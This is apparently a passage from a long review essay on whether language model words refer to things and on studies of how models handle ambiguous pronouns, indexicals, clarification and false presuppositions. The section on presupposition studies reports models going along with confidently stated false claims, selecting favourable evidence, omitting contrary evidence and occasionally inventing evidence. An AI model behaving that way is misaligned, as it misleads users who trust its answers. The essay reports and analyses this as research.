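Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Their words still referred to different liquids, because each community had always used the word for the liquid around it. Putnam also pointed out that speakers rely on experts. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech.

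Suppose a language model trains on the sentence Luke read and outputs the same false claim. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the model's lack of experience with Peano does not prevent it from referring to him, since Luke has none either. The training text contains uses of "Peano" that lead back to Peano, whether or not the model can trace them. Rhee reports that the philosopher Steffen Koch (2025) defends a stronger version of this argument, in which names and certain other terms in a model's output inherit their reference from the training data.

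It is still unclear whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen think models look more like Luke, but they don't claim to have proved it. Membership might require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", but models are best at learning relations between words. A requirement that speakers intend to refer is harder to dismiss. Few speakers think explicitly about their linguistic community, and small children can refer, so the intention could be no more than an implicit aim to use words as others do. If intentions require consciousness or goals of one's own, many people will say that a model can't have even this one.

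Mandelkern and Linzen also describe Izzy, who has lived from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is a screen of text. Izzy gradually learns to exchange messages about as well as anyone else. Most people would probably say that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes about him. The example counts strongly against the claim that reference requires experience of the referent, but it is less helpful on the question of intentions, because readers will naturally assume that Izzy, being human, has them.

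Under externalism, reference is easy to achieve, so it is a weak sign of reliability. Luke refers to Peano even though his beliefs about Peano are wrong. If a model's words refer in the same way, that gives a user no reason to believe what the model outputs about Peano.

### Information about the world and a history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière borrow from theories of how brain states represent things. On their account, a state inside a system refers to something in the world only if the state carries information about that thing and a selection process kept the state because it carries that information. Their account does not rely on whether models belong to a community of speakers.

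They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. People perceive and act in the world, their experience shapes what they write, and their writing shapes the model's parameters. Even the form of a sentence can reflect events, as when "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them. The link from the world to the model is indirect, but most people also know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, and we still take their word "uranium" to refer to something.

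One reply, suggested by Harnad's zebra example, is that a person who reads about uranium can build on words such as "metal" and "heavy", which they learned partly by touching and lifting things, whereas a model trained only on text has no such base. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in their Brains Blog post that models differ substantially from humans in depending completely on other people's contact with the world, but they do not think this prevents reference.

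Carrying information is not enough for representation, because a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire is not an error. A state can be wrong when it has a function. Some neurons in the visual system evolved because responding to edges helped animals survive. If such a neuron responds when there is no edge, it fails to perform its function and so misrepresents the scene.

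A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, which concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two ways training might add a function that concerns the world.

The more straightforward way is through training on human preferences. If raters reward accurate answers, the training favours internal states that help the model produce them, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. A state can have this function and still sometimes fail at it. But raters reward what *seems* accurate to them, so the training may have selected some states for tracking the raters' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to areas where the training emphasised factual accuracy, and it is most convincing where raters could check an answer against the facts.

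They propose more tentatively that predicting text might be enough by itself in some areas. People can describe the same situation in a vast number of ways. A model that encodes the situation behind a text can therefore predict the text more efficiently than one that memorises strings of words, and training favours efficiency.

The best evidence for this comes from Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its training data included neither the rules nor images of a board. Researchers nevertheless found patterns in its internal activity that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) then changed the pattern for a square from "yours" to "mine". The model's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board, which shows that it was using the encoded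 position.

However, Othello is an unusually favourable case. It has a fixed set of pieces and exact rules, and the moves so far determine the position. Most text leaves much about its subject undetermined. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction alone to produce reference only in limited areas.

Their account also implies that two identical models can differ in whether their words refer to anything. If a model with random parameters happened to match a trained model exactly, both would produce the same answers, but the untrained model's words would refer to nothing because no process had selected its states for any function. This result is strange, but it follows from a theory on which functions come from history.

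For similar reasons, Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that cameras or a robot body automatically make a model's words refer. A text model that only translates requests into commands for a separate robot controller gains nothing from the robot's movements. Their blog post contrasts this setup with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, body positions and actions. In these systems, training keeps some internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

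Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that such theories only add another verbal description of grounding, which is not itself a connection to the world. But a theory of grounding doesn't have to be such a connection to be correct, just as a description of the heart doesn't have to pump blood. If the two conditions are the right ones, a model's states would refer by meeting them. Critics would do better to question whether these conditions, which philosophers developed for animals, are the right ones for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave that open.

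### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill instead locate meaning largely in the relations among a system's internal states, which philosophers call conceptual or inferential role. For example, someone who understands "larger" can infer from "Mars is larger than Mercury" that Mercury is smaller than Mars. On this view, a model that has learned a rich network of such relations would have captured an important part of what the words mean, without any contact with planets.

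This is a natural account of words such as "and", "if" and "larger", which mainly connect other words. It works less well for "water". Before they knew any chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth drew the same inferences from the word but referred to different liquids, so inferences alone cannot fix reference. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that reference is only one part of meaning, as the title of their paper suggests. That would defend their account of meaning, but it would not settle what a model's words refer to.

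### Getting around the problem

In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad still holds that models such as ChatGPT lack the direct sensory connection between words and things that his original solution required. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé draw on him in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) to argue that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it. The people who wrote the training text had already connected their words to the world by seeing, acting and holding one another accountable for what they said. A model can reuse the resulting patterns without making any such connection itself. Floridi and colleagues call this "epistemic parasitism".

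They compare how a person and a model get from a question to claims about the world. A person can read and interpret texts, but can also look at the world directly. A model computes an output from a prompt, and a reader then interprets it. The model never experiences the world directly. In their view, search tools and databases do not change this because they only supply more content, and cameras do not change it because an image file is another representation.

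That argument also applies to experiments that seem to show grounding emerging on its own. Floridi and colleagues discuss a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues found that a matching scene or caption helped models predict a word more than could be explained by how often words appear together in text. Disabling some of the components that carried this information made the predictions worse. Floridi and colleagues reply that the models have learned to connect one kind of representation with another.

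This reply may imply that people cannot refer to what they see, since human vision also reaches the brain as signals from the eyes. Nobody accepts that conclusion, so Floridi and colleagues must say what makes human signals different. They appeal to lived experience and to people's responsibility for what they assert. Readers who think reference requires such experience and responsibility will side with Floridi and colleagues, but the externalist and selection theories were designed to explain reference without either.

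The dispute with Coelho Mollo and Millière is therefore smaller than it looks. Both sides accept that a model's states may track features of the world and that, for a model trained on text, this depends on what people wrote. They disagree about whether such an inherited link counts as the model's own reference. Floridi and colleagues also argue that hallucinations are inevitable because models lack grounding, which is harder to accept. Luke gets Peano wrong even though his words refer, and a model without reference might still reproduce accurate text every time.

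### Referential profiles

Rhee accepts the externalist argument but thinks it leaves out how a model uses the reference it has supposedly inherited. The word "Paris" can mean the French capital, the home of the Louvre, the attacks of 2015 or a town in Texas. A person who refers to Paris can usually tell these apart, accept corrections, draw sensible inferences and recognise the city under another description. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a *referential profile* and suggests that reference consists more in such a profile than in a single link between a word and an object. People can talk about Paris without having the same mental images of it, as long as their profiles overlap enough.

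A model has no memories of Paris, but Rhee argues that training can turn the traces of such profiles in text into numbers. As a model processes a prompt, it repeatedly updates the vector for each token in light of the surrounding tokens. It ends up with a vector *h* for the current context and gives each possible next token *v* a score:

z(v) = ⟨h, e(v)⟩ + b(v).

Here e(v) is a vector the model has learned for the token, b(v) is a constant, and the term in angle brackets is larger the more closely the two vectors align. After "Paris is the capital of", *h* should align well with the vector for "France", but after a passage about Paris, Texas, it should favour different tokens. Each training example also lowers the scores of the tokens that did not come next, so over many examples the model learns to separate the profiles. Rhee suggests that hallucinations often occur when the context activates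 the wrong profile, as when a model answers a question about the Texan town with facts about the French city.

The evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept producing text related to the bridge. Rhee takes this to show that the model has combined the tokens in the bridge's name into something like a profile of one particular thing. In the earlier model BERT, Dai and colleagues (2022) identified neurons that contribute to specific facts, such as which city is a country's capital, and explored using them to update or erase those facts. Rhee stresses that different wordings can draw on the same fact, which suggests that the model isn't merely recalling a fixed phrase. Rhee also cites work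 from 2026 in which changing activity associated with emotion concepts influenced models' behaviour, but does not take this to show that the models feel anything.

Interventions like these are better evidence than a correlation because they show that the pattern affects what the model does, but they don't show that the pattern refers to the bridge. A model could presumably form an equally rich and steerable profile of Sherlock Holmes, who never existed. Two models trained on identical text, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, would have the same internal pattern for "water", yet according to externalists their words would refer to different liquids. Looking inside a model can show how it organises what people have written about something, but finding out what the words refer to, if anything, also requires knowing their history. Rhee seems to accept much of this, calling the interpretability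 findings indirect evidence and saying that reference comes from human practice.

### From "train" to "the earlier train"

If the defenders of reference are right, a model's word "train" refers to trains because people have used the word that way for about two centuries and the model learned it from them. But this doesn't help the user whose meeting has moved, because which train "the earlier train" refers to also depends on who says it and when. The training text can connect "train" with trains in general, but nothing in it singles out the 7:42 that the user looked up last night.

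An externalist might answer that the model's phrase gets its referent from the user, much as Luke's "Peano" gets its referent from other speakers. If the user means the 7:42, perhaps the model's "the earlier train" also refers to the 7:42. But the conversation has not established which train that is, and the model would give the same advice if the user had meant the 8:15, so getting a referent this way does not make the model's answer depend on the situation.

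Othello-GPT had an advantage here because it could work out the whole board position from the list of moves in its input. The user's two sentences don't contain enough information to establish the facts about the meeting or the trains.

The formal framework of Floridi and colleagues is useful on this point, whatever one thinks of their view on grounding. Let *h* be a person's circumstances and let P(h) be the set of claims that a well-informed person could reliably make in those circumstances. Several people in different circumstances may type the same prompt *c*. An answer is safe for all of them only if every claim in it belongs to

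⋂ P(h), taken over every *h* that leads to the prompt *c*.

The symbol ⋂ means that only claims found in every set remain. Three users ask whether they should still take the earlier train. One user's meeting has moved to 11:00, another's has moved to 15:00, and the third's has become a video call. The answer "That depends on when the meeting now starts and whether you still have to travel" is in all three sets, but "Yes, the earlier train is the better choice" is not.

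## Unresolved reference in a conversation

Many expressions besides "the earlier train" refer to different things depending on when, where and by whom they are used. Pronouns, descriptions and words such as "here" each get their referent in a different way, but a reply containing any of them can read fluently even when the referent has not been settled.

### How the occasion supplies a referent

Listeners use the context and whatever else they know to work out what pronouns such as "it", "he" and "they" refer to. *Un-considering Contextual Information* (Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz, 2025) gives the example "John told Bill that he should get promoted". Here "he" is probably Bill if John is a humble, supportive colleague, but probably John if John is arrogant.

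The referent can even be something that nobody has mentioned. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) discusses sentences such as "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it", where "it" could be the engine, the boxcar, or the train they now form. In earlier experiments, people tended to choose the train. Dang and colleagues found that three small models (seven or eight billion parameters) failed to detect the ambiguity unless the prompt pointed towards it. A reply such as "It should arrive on Thursday" would sound fine with any of the three referents.

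A definite description, such as "the red end" or "the earlier train", refers to the one thing that fits it, usually among the things relevant to the conversation. If two things fit, it doesn't pick out either one. In one of the building games described below, a player asks for a tower "on top of the red end" of a structure where two ends could count as red. A partner could answer "Done, the tower is on the red end" without either player noticing that they had different ends in mind.

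Indexicals are words such as "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". In the classic account, which the philosopher David Kaplan gave in the 1970s, each has a fixed rule, called its character, that determines its referent from the circumstances of an utterance. "I" refers to the speaker, "here" to the place, and "tomorrow" to the day after the utterance. The rules are simple, but applying them requires information about the circumstances. A model that hasn't been given the date can still write "Tomorrow is a good day to travel", and a user who reads that reply the next morning may take it to mean a different day.

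### Why can it fly?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for one sentence each about a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and then asks, "Why can it fly?" Common sense rules out the drum, but nothing in the conversation favours the helicopter over the owl. Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, built a test from conversations like this. They took eight properties, such as being able to fly, being sweet and being made of wood, from ConceptNet, a database of commonsense facts, and made two sets:

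- *ClearRef* has 52 conversations, each with one thing that fits the question and one that does not. A helicopter and a drum would leave only the helicopter.
- *SharedRef* has 227 conversations, each with two things that fit and one that does not, so common sense cannot settle the matter.

Ellinger and Groh ran five models from 2024 and early 2025 on both sets in five languages. Another model sorted the replies into categories and listed the things each reply mentioned. On 500 English replies, its sorting agreed with a human's 98% of the time. An *answer attempt* commits to at least one interpretation. A *hedge* uses conditional language, such as "if you mean the owl". A *clarification* asks what the user meant without offering an interpretation, and a *refusal* neither answers nor asks.

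Under the scoring rule, a clarification is always correct. A hedge is correct if it names at least one of the things. An answer attempt on SharedRef is correct only if it names both things that fit. Ellinger and Groh also count "direct" replies, which name exactly the things that fit, because these require the least effort from the user.

On ClearRef, every model scored above 90% in every language. SharedRef separated them, and so did adding the sentence "Respond in simple language" to the question. These are the English results:

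| Model | Correct | Direct | Correct, simple language | Direct, simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 37% | 18% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 30% | 33% | 23% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 61% | 4% | 48% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 6% | 12% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 7% | 5% | 4% |

The most striking result is GPT-4o's fall from 81% to 18%. With the ordinary question, it hedged in about 35% of its replies across the five languages and asked for clarification in about 5%. With the request for simple language, 97% of all the models' replies were attempts to answer, usually naming only one of the two candidates. Simple language doesn't prevent a model from asking for clarification, since "Do you mean the helicopter or the owl?" is simpler than an explanation of lift. The effect matters because children, language learners and people with cognitive impairments are among those who benefit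 most from simple language.

Two further experiments suggest that the models often chose a candidate without comparing it with the others. When Ellinger and Groh tried every order of the three things in English, the models picked the third more often than the second (43% against 23% with simple language), although the order has no bearing on what can fly. They also told GPT-4o to apply common sense first, then ask for clarification if the question was still ambiguous. Its score on the ordinary questions fell to 44%, because about half the time it chose one candidate and ignored the other.

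### Whether an answer that covers both should count

GPT-4o tried to answer in only 30% of its English replies to the ordinary questions, so hedges and clarifications can account for at most 70 of its 81 points. The remaining 11 to 30 points must come from answers that explained both the helicopter and the owl. Whether those answers deserve credit is debatable.

Answers that cover both the owl and the helicopter serve the user. Someone who meant the owl has to read an extra sentence about rotors, but learns how owls fly without having to write another message. An answer about only the helicopter would be just as true but would leave that user's question unanswered. Truth is therefore too weak a standard here, because an unresolved reference can easily lead to a true answer to a question the user did not ask.

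However, covering both meanings does not show that a model noticed the ambiguity. The user wrote "it", but the reply answers a question about "they". A model that explained every flying thing in the conversation would get the same credit as one that recognised two possible meanings. The strategy also works only when the two explanations are compatible. If a user with two draft files writes "delete it", deleting both is far worse than asking which one. If "the earlier train" could be the 7:42 or the 8:15, the user cannot follow advice to take both.

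The rule is a reasonable measure of whether a reply helps with short factual questions, but a poor measure of whether a model has resolved the reference or would act safely on it. It is also too generous to questions, because it gives full marks even to needless ones. In another experiment, Ellinger and Groh trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,388 pairs of replies to prefer direct ones. On SharedRef questions about properties other than flying, its correct replies rose from 13% to 96%. On ClearRef, it now often hedged or asked when only one thing fitted, but the rule doesn't penalize needless questions, and its score hardly changed.

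### High scores that come from a bias

Indexicals allow a cleaner test because, in the standard account, the surrounding story should not affect what they refer to. In "Peter says that I am smart", "I" refers to the person saying the sentence, even if the story describes Peter as vain. Only direct quotation changes this, so in "Peter says, 'I am smart'", "I" refers to Peter.

Oğuz and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 100 sentences for each of "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". Each sentence appeared with and without quotation marks, and after two different stories. One story made the actual speaker's situation the natural reading, and the other favoured the situation of the person whose words the sentence reports. That gave 1,600 questions, each with two answers to choose from. The design is useful because it exposes shortcuts. The table shows the scores that three ways of choosing would earn:

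| Way of choosing | Unquoted, story favours speaker | Unquoted, story favours Peter | Quoted, story favours speaker | Quoted, story favours Peter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the grammar | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always choose the speaker's situation | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow the story | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Oğuz and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, all from 2024. The models averaged 99% accuracy in interpreting "I" in unquoted sentences. GPT-4o and Gemini also averaged above 94% on quoted sentences, where the right answer is the opposite, so a bias towards the speaker cannot explain their success. Such a bias may explain part of DeepSeek's success, because its accuracy fell to 17% on quoted sentences when the story favoured the speaker.

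The results for "tomorrow" match the second row of the table. Claude and Gemini chose the day after the actual utterance every time, GPT-4o did so 94% of the time, and DeepSeek 83%. Always choosing that day gives Claude and Gemini perfect scores on unquoted sentences but zero on quoted ones. Oğuz and colleagues rightly call the high scores illusory. Without the quoted sentences, both models would have appeared to understand "tomorrow" perfectly.

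With "here", the models followed the pattern in the third row, at least in unquoted sentences. Suppose someone in Boston describes a friend's life in Atlanta and adds, "He says that the food is great here." By the rule, "here" is Boston, but a story about Atlanta makes the models tend to answer Atlanta. Oğuz and colleagues report accuracies above 96% with one kind of story and below 2% with the other, though the figures fit their description better as the share of answers that chose the reported place. On either reading, the answers depended almost entirely on the story rather than the place of utterance. Quotation marks reduced the story's influence, and DeepSeek then scored above 97%.

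The study did not test people, who might also have made mistakes on such sentences. People also use "here" more loosely than the rule allows, such as when they point at a map and say "we're meeting here". But the study's opening example shows why the habit matters. When a speaker in Los Angeles uses the word "here", the model recommends Central Park and the Statue of Liberty, which are both in New York.

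### When a clear sentence becomes ambiguous

A model that tracks reference should respond differently when a sentence leaves it unclear who a pronoun refers to. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,930 short sentences. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", "he" is almost certainly Matthew. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", either woman could be moving. People and models chose from five answers, from "definitely" one person to "definitely" the other, with "mostly ambiguous" in the middle.

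People agreed on an answer for 21.6% of the clear sentences and 9.4% of the ambiguous ones, a drop of 12.2 percentage points. That is about four times the drop in GPT-4o's consistency (3.1 points) and six times the drop in Llama 3.1 70B's (2.1 points).

The ratio is an imperfect comparison because it sets agreement among different people against agreement among three runs of one model, which have far more in common than separate people do. The answers themselves are better evidence. On ambiguous sentences, people moved clearly towards "mostly ambiguous", whereas GPT-4o moved only slightly and Llama did not move.

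Shore and colleagues then tried to improve the models' performance with different prompts, and found a trade-off between flagging ambiguous sentences and resolving clear ones. When they asked only who the pronoun referred to, GPT-4o got 88% of the clear sentences right but flagged only 23% of the ambiguous ones. When they invited it to answer "Ambiguous", it flagged 83% but got only 42% of the clear ones right. When they began the question with "Wait", it flagged almost every ambiguous sentence but got only 5% of the clear ones right. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was no better than GPT-4o at doing both.

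People scored 77% on clear sentences and 78% on ambiguous ones, but the scoring favored them. "Probably Matthew" counted as correct for a clear sentence and as noticing the ambiguity in an ambiguous one, so a cautious person could get credit for both by always answering "probably". The models had to give a name or answer "Ambiguous". If only "definitely" counts on the clear sentences, people score 51%, not far above GPT-4o's 42%. The trade-off in the models is real, but the study exaggerates how easily people avoid it.

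A related gap appears with ambiguous questions in general. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models of about the same age often recognised that a question was ambiguous when asked to judge it, but asked for clarification in at most about 5% of replies when just asked to answer it.

### People often don't ask either

It may be unfair to expect models to ask about every unclear reference if people don't. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) supports this objection with a study of 100 dialogues from a Minecraft building game, in which an architect who can see a target structure instructs a builder who can't. Experts had marked 16 references to objects or places as ambiguous. The human builders asked about none of them. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, asked a relevant question about five, although its instructions required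 it to ask if anything was unclear.

In the dialogues, builders asked 182 clarification questions and made 218 requests for confirmation, but these were mostly about the task, such as which colour or direction the architect wanted. Builders often placed a few blocks and then asked, "like that?" Acting before asking can create extra work. When one architect said "the previous one", the builder picked the wrong block, and the architect had to explain before the builder corrected it. Given the same instruction, a model asked which of two positions the architect meant.

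Whether it would have been better to ask depends on how serious a mistake would be. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a shopping game that makes this easy to calculate. A customer asks, "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets. The model gains 1 point for choosing the right jacket, loses 1 point for choosing the wrong one, and loses 0.1 points for each question it asks. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best guess is right.

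1. Guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average.
2. Asking one question that settles the matter, then answering, earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.
3. Asking is therefore better whenever 2*p* − 1 < 0.9, which means whenever *p* is below 0.95.

With two equally likely jackets, guessing scores 0 on average, so asking is far better. Suppose instead that undoing a mistake lowers the score by only 0.1, as it might when the fix is moving a block. A guess then scores 1 if right and 0.9 if wrong, so asking first never scores higher. The human builders were probably being sensible, because the architect could see a wrong block and say so. But a user who gets a fluent answer about the wrong train may not discover the mistake until they reach the platform.

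The fairness objection therefore shows that not every unasked question should count as a failure, but it doesn't excuse a model whose questions have little to do with what is unclear. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's game, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B asked nothing in 74% of the ambiguous cases but asked something in 52% of the clear ones, mostly offering to add an item to the cart or to help with something else. It earned less than a policy of never asking. Training on worked examples fixed this completely, but the game made the decision easy because it listed the candidate objects, and the list had only one object whenever the reference was clear.

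### Newer models and harder contexts

Most of these results describe models that their developers have since replaced, and newer models have partly improved. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, had models identify one of three coloured grids from a person's description and told them to ask if unsure. GPT-5-mini asked for clarification on 6% of the easiest items and 17% of the harder ones. When it could not ask, it got 91% of all items right but only 71% of those it later asked about, so it mostly asked about items it found harder. The older Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked for clarification on 24% of items, regardless of difficulty, and only 42% of its questions were relevant.

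*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) comes closest to a retest with recent models. The task was to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments meant several people, one specific person or nobody in particular. In one example, a commenter is discouraged to see "them" post on social media without answering an email, and an earlier comment shows that "them" is one artist. Kimi K3 got 94.5% right, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of 48 people, and only one of the 73 human participants did better. The best models therefore no longer have a general weakness in resolving pronouns that have a definite answer. Coreference scores still need cautious reading, because *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) found that benchmarks rank models differently and that small changes in a test can make models fail.

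Hartmann left out comments that were ambiguous even in context, so the study resembles ClearRef more than SharedRef. But it did test whether GPT-5, released in 2025, could tell when it needed more context. When told to be cautious about opening the surrounding Reddit thread, GPT-5 opened it for only 14 of the 34 comments that Hartmann had marked as needing it. Without that instruction, it opened the thread for 28 of the 34, but also for 78 others that did not need it. Its accuracy was 84% when it opened a thread and 94% when it did not. Some of that difference may be because the comments for which it opened threads were harder. But on the 34 comments that needed context, both versions with access to the threads did worse than a version without access.

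## Assumptions built into the question

A question can be clear and still assume something false. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) gives the example "Which year did Albert Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" The reference to Einstein is clear, but his prize was for physics, so any year given as an answer is wrong.

### How to recognise a presupposition

A presupposition is something a sentence assumes rather than asserts. "Nadia stopped smoking" implies that she doesn't smoke now and that she used to. The standard test is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question. "Nadia didn't stop smoking" and "Did Nadia stop smoking?" don't imply that she doesn't smoke now, but both still imply that she used to, so her having smoked is the presupposition.

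Linguists call the words that carry presuppositions triggers. Four common ones are:

| Trigger | Example | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| stop | "Has Nadia stopped smoking?" | She used to smoke. |
| still | "Is Nadia still in Leeds?" | She was in Leeds before. |
| why | "Why did Nadia resign?" | She resigned. |
| the | "Is the manager in?" | There is a manager. |

For "why", the test uses statements. Both "I know why Nadia resigned" and "I don't know why Nadia resigned" imply that she resigned. Answering the first question with a plain yes or no accepts that Nadia smoked, so anyone who wants to deny that has to say more than yes or no.

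### Accommodation

In the 1970s, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker explained presupposition through common ground, the information that people in a conversation treat as shared. Let C be the set of all possible situations that fit this information. When someone asserts a sentence and the others accept it, they remove from C every situation in which the sentence is false. A sentence that presupposes p is appropriate only if p is already true in every situation in C.

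Speakers often break this requirement. Someone who arrives late might say "Sorry, my car wouldn't start" to a colleague who didn't know they had a car, and the colleague then assumes that they do. David Lewis described this in 1979 as a rule of accommodation. If someone says something that requires p, and p hasn't yet been presupposed, then p becomes presupposed at that moment, other things being equal and within certain limits. In Stalnaker's terms, the listener first removes from C every situation in which p is false, then deals with the rest of the sentence.

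People often assume more than a sentence strictly requires. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026) discusses the sentence "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife". Formal theories predict that this sentence presupposes only that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets, but people usually conclude that he has a wife whether or not he hates sonnets.

Accommodation is normally cooperative. The latecomer knows whether they own a car, so a colleague who asked for proof would waste time and be rather rude. Accommodation goes wrong when the speaker is a poor authority on p and something important depends on whether p is true. Lewis's rule changes what people take for granted without changing the facts. If p is false, accommodating it removes the actual situation from C, yet the conversation can continue without contradiction.

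"Should I still take the earlier train?" has at least two presuppositions. "Still" presupposes that the user already planned to take the train, which a model should accept because users know their own plans. "The" presupposes that there is such a train, which depends on today's timetable and is false if the railway has cancelled it, whatever the user assumes. The user is asking whether the plan still makes sense after something has changed, so a model that treats the old plan as evidence for taking the train has accommodated too much.

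### When the user sounds sure

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested how models respond as users express a belief more strongly. They collected 13,056 claims: 1,945 about health, 693 from science, and 10,418 from a game in which players wrote deceptive claims based on Wikipedia. They then put each claim into five kinds of request. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile (it is west):

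- **Neutral (level 0):** the user asks whether the claim is true.
- **Mild (level 1):** the user has heard the claim and asks to know more.
- **Unequivocal (level 2):** the user describes the claim as widely accepted and asks for further evidence.
- **Writing request (level 3):** the user mentions credible sources and asks for help with an article confirming the claim.
- **Writing demand (level 4):** the user tells the model to compile a report confirming the claim.

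The researchers ran six models in December 2025 and January 2026, with and without reasoning, which is text that a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. Another model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. On 397 responses that people had also labelled, the judge did well (an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). For a false claim, only disagreement counted as correct, so the "unchallenged" claims below include some that received a neutral response. These are the results with reasoning on:

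| False claims left unchallenged | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21% | 31% | 37% | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20% | 29% | 31% | 40% | 45% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 21% | 30% | 32% | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 21% | 29% | 33% | 39% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 22% | 26% | 32% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 21% | 24% | 30% | 41% |

The models left 26 to 42% of false claims unchallenged across all five levels, and 37 to 70% at the strongest level. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the gains were uneven. For Qwen 3 8B, it raised the share of false claims rejected from 55% to 67% but lowered the share of true claims affirmed from 77% to 70%.

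At level 0, where the user assumed nothing, models still failed to challenge 15 to 21% of false claims, probably mostly because their knowledge was missing or wrong. Moving from a neutral question to an unequivocal one raised the failure rate by 8 to 15 points. Most of the larger increases came at levels 3 and 4, where the user asks for a one-sided article and the model is also following an instruction. The 70% failure rate applies to these writing requests rather than to questions, though a false report can do real harm.

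Many of these requests also fail the linguists' test for presupposition, which is whether a claim is still taken for granted when the sentence is negated. "It is *not* widely accepted that the Sphinx is east of the Nile" does not presuppose that it is there. The user in the study reports or asserts the claim, so the results mainly show how models respond to expressed confidence. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), studied presupposition in the stricter sense, varying the trigger, the surrounding construction and the probability of the scenario.

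Stronger wording also increased agreement with true claims. GPT-OSS 20B affirmed 64% of them at level 0 and 81% at level 4. But as users sounded surer, both GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Pro became worse at separating true claims from false ones. A rough measure of this ability is percentage accuracy on true claims plus percentage accuracy on false ones, minus 100, so a model that agreed with everything would score 0. GPT-OSS fell from 43 to 11, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 64 to 50.

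### How small errors grow

Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had supported false claims, 30 for each model at each of the four non-neutral levels. The reasoning text expressed uncertainty in 57% of cases. In 82% of those, the model made minor errors while gathering supporting evidence, then built on them until it reached a coherent, confident and false conclusion. In 43% of all cases, the reasoning selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% involved invented evidence, almost always at levels 3 and 4.

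These figures describe only failures. Without a matching sample of successes, nobody can tell whether uncertainty in the reasoning is more common before wrong answers than before right ones. The paper also calls the selective use of evidence "deceptive", which suggests an intention that the text alone can't establish.

The researchers offer three explanations, which they present as beliefs rather than findings:

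1. *Models treat agreement as the outcome the user wants.* The rise in agreement with both true and false claims fits this. But a user's statement that something is widely accepted is also weak evidence for it, and a model that is unsure might reasonably give it some weight. Older evidence supports the first reading more directly: Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes models such as GPT-4 going along with illogical medical requests even when they had the knowledge to object.
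2. *Training reasoning models to produce a single correct answer pushes them towards a firm conclusion.* Neutral responses did become rarer with reasoning. On claims that are partly true, where neutrality was correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 19% accuracy to 5%. Both Qwen models improved slightly on such claims, however, so the pattern isn't universal.
3. *Models backtrack less in factual reasoning than in mathematics, because a wrong fact produces fewer signs of error.* This is plausible, but the study included no mathematical tasks for comparison.

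### Hidden premises and newer models

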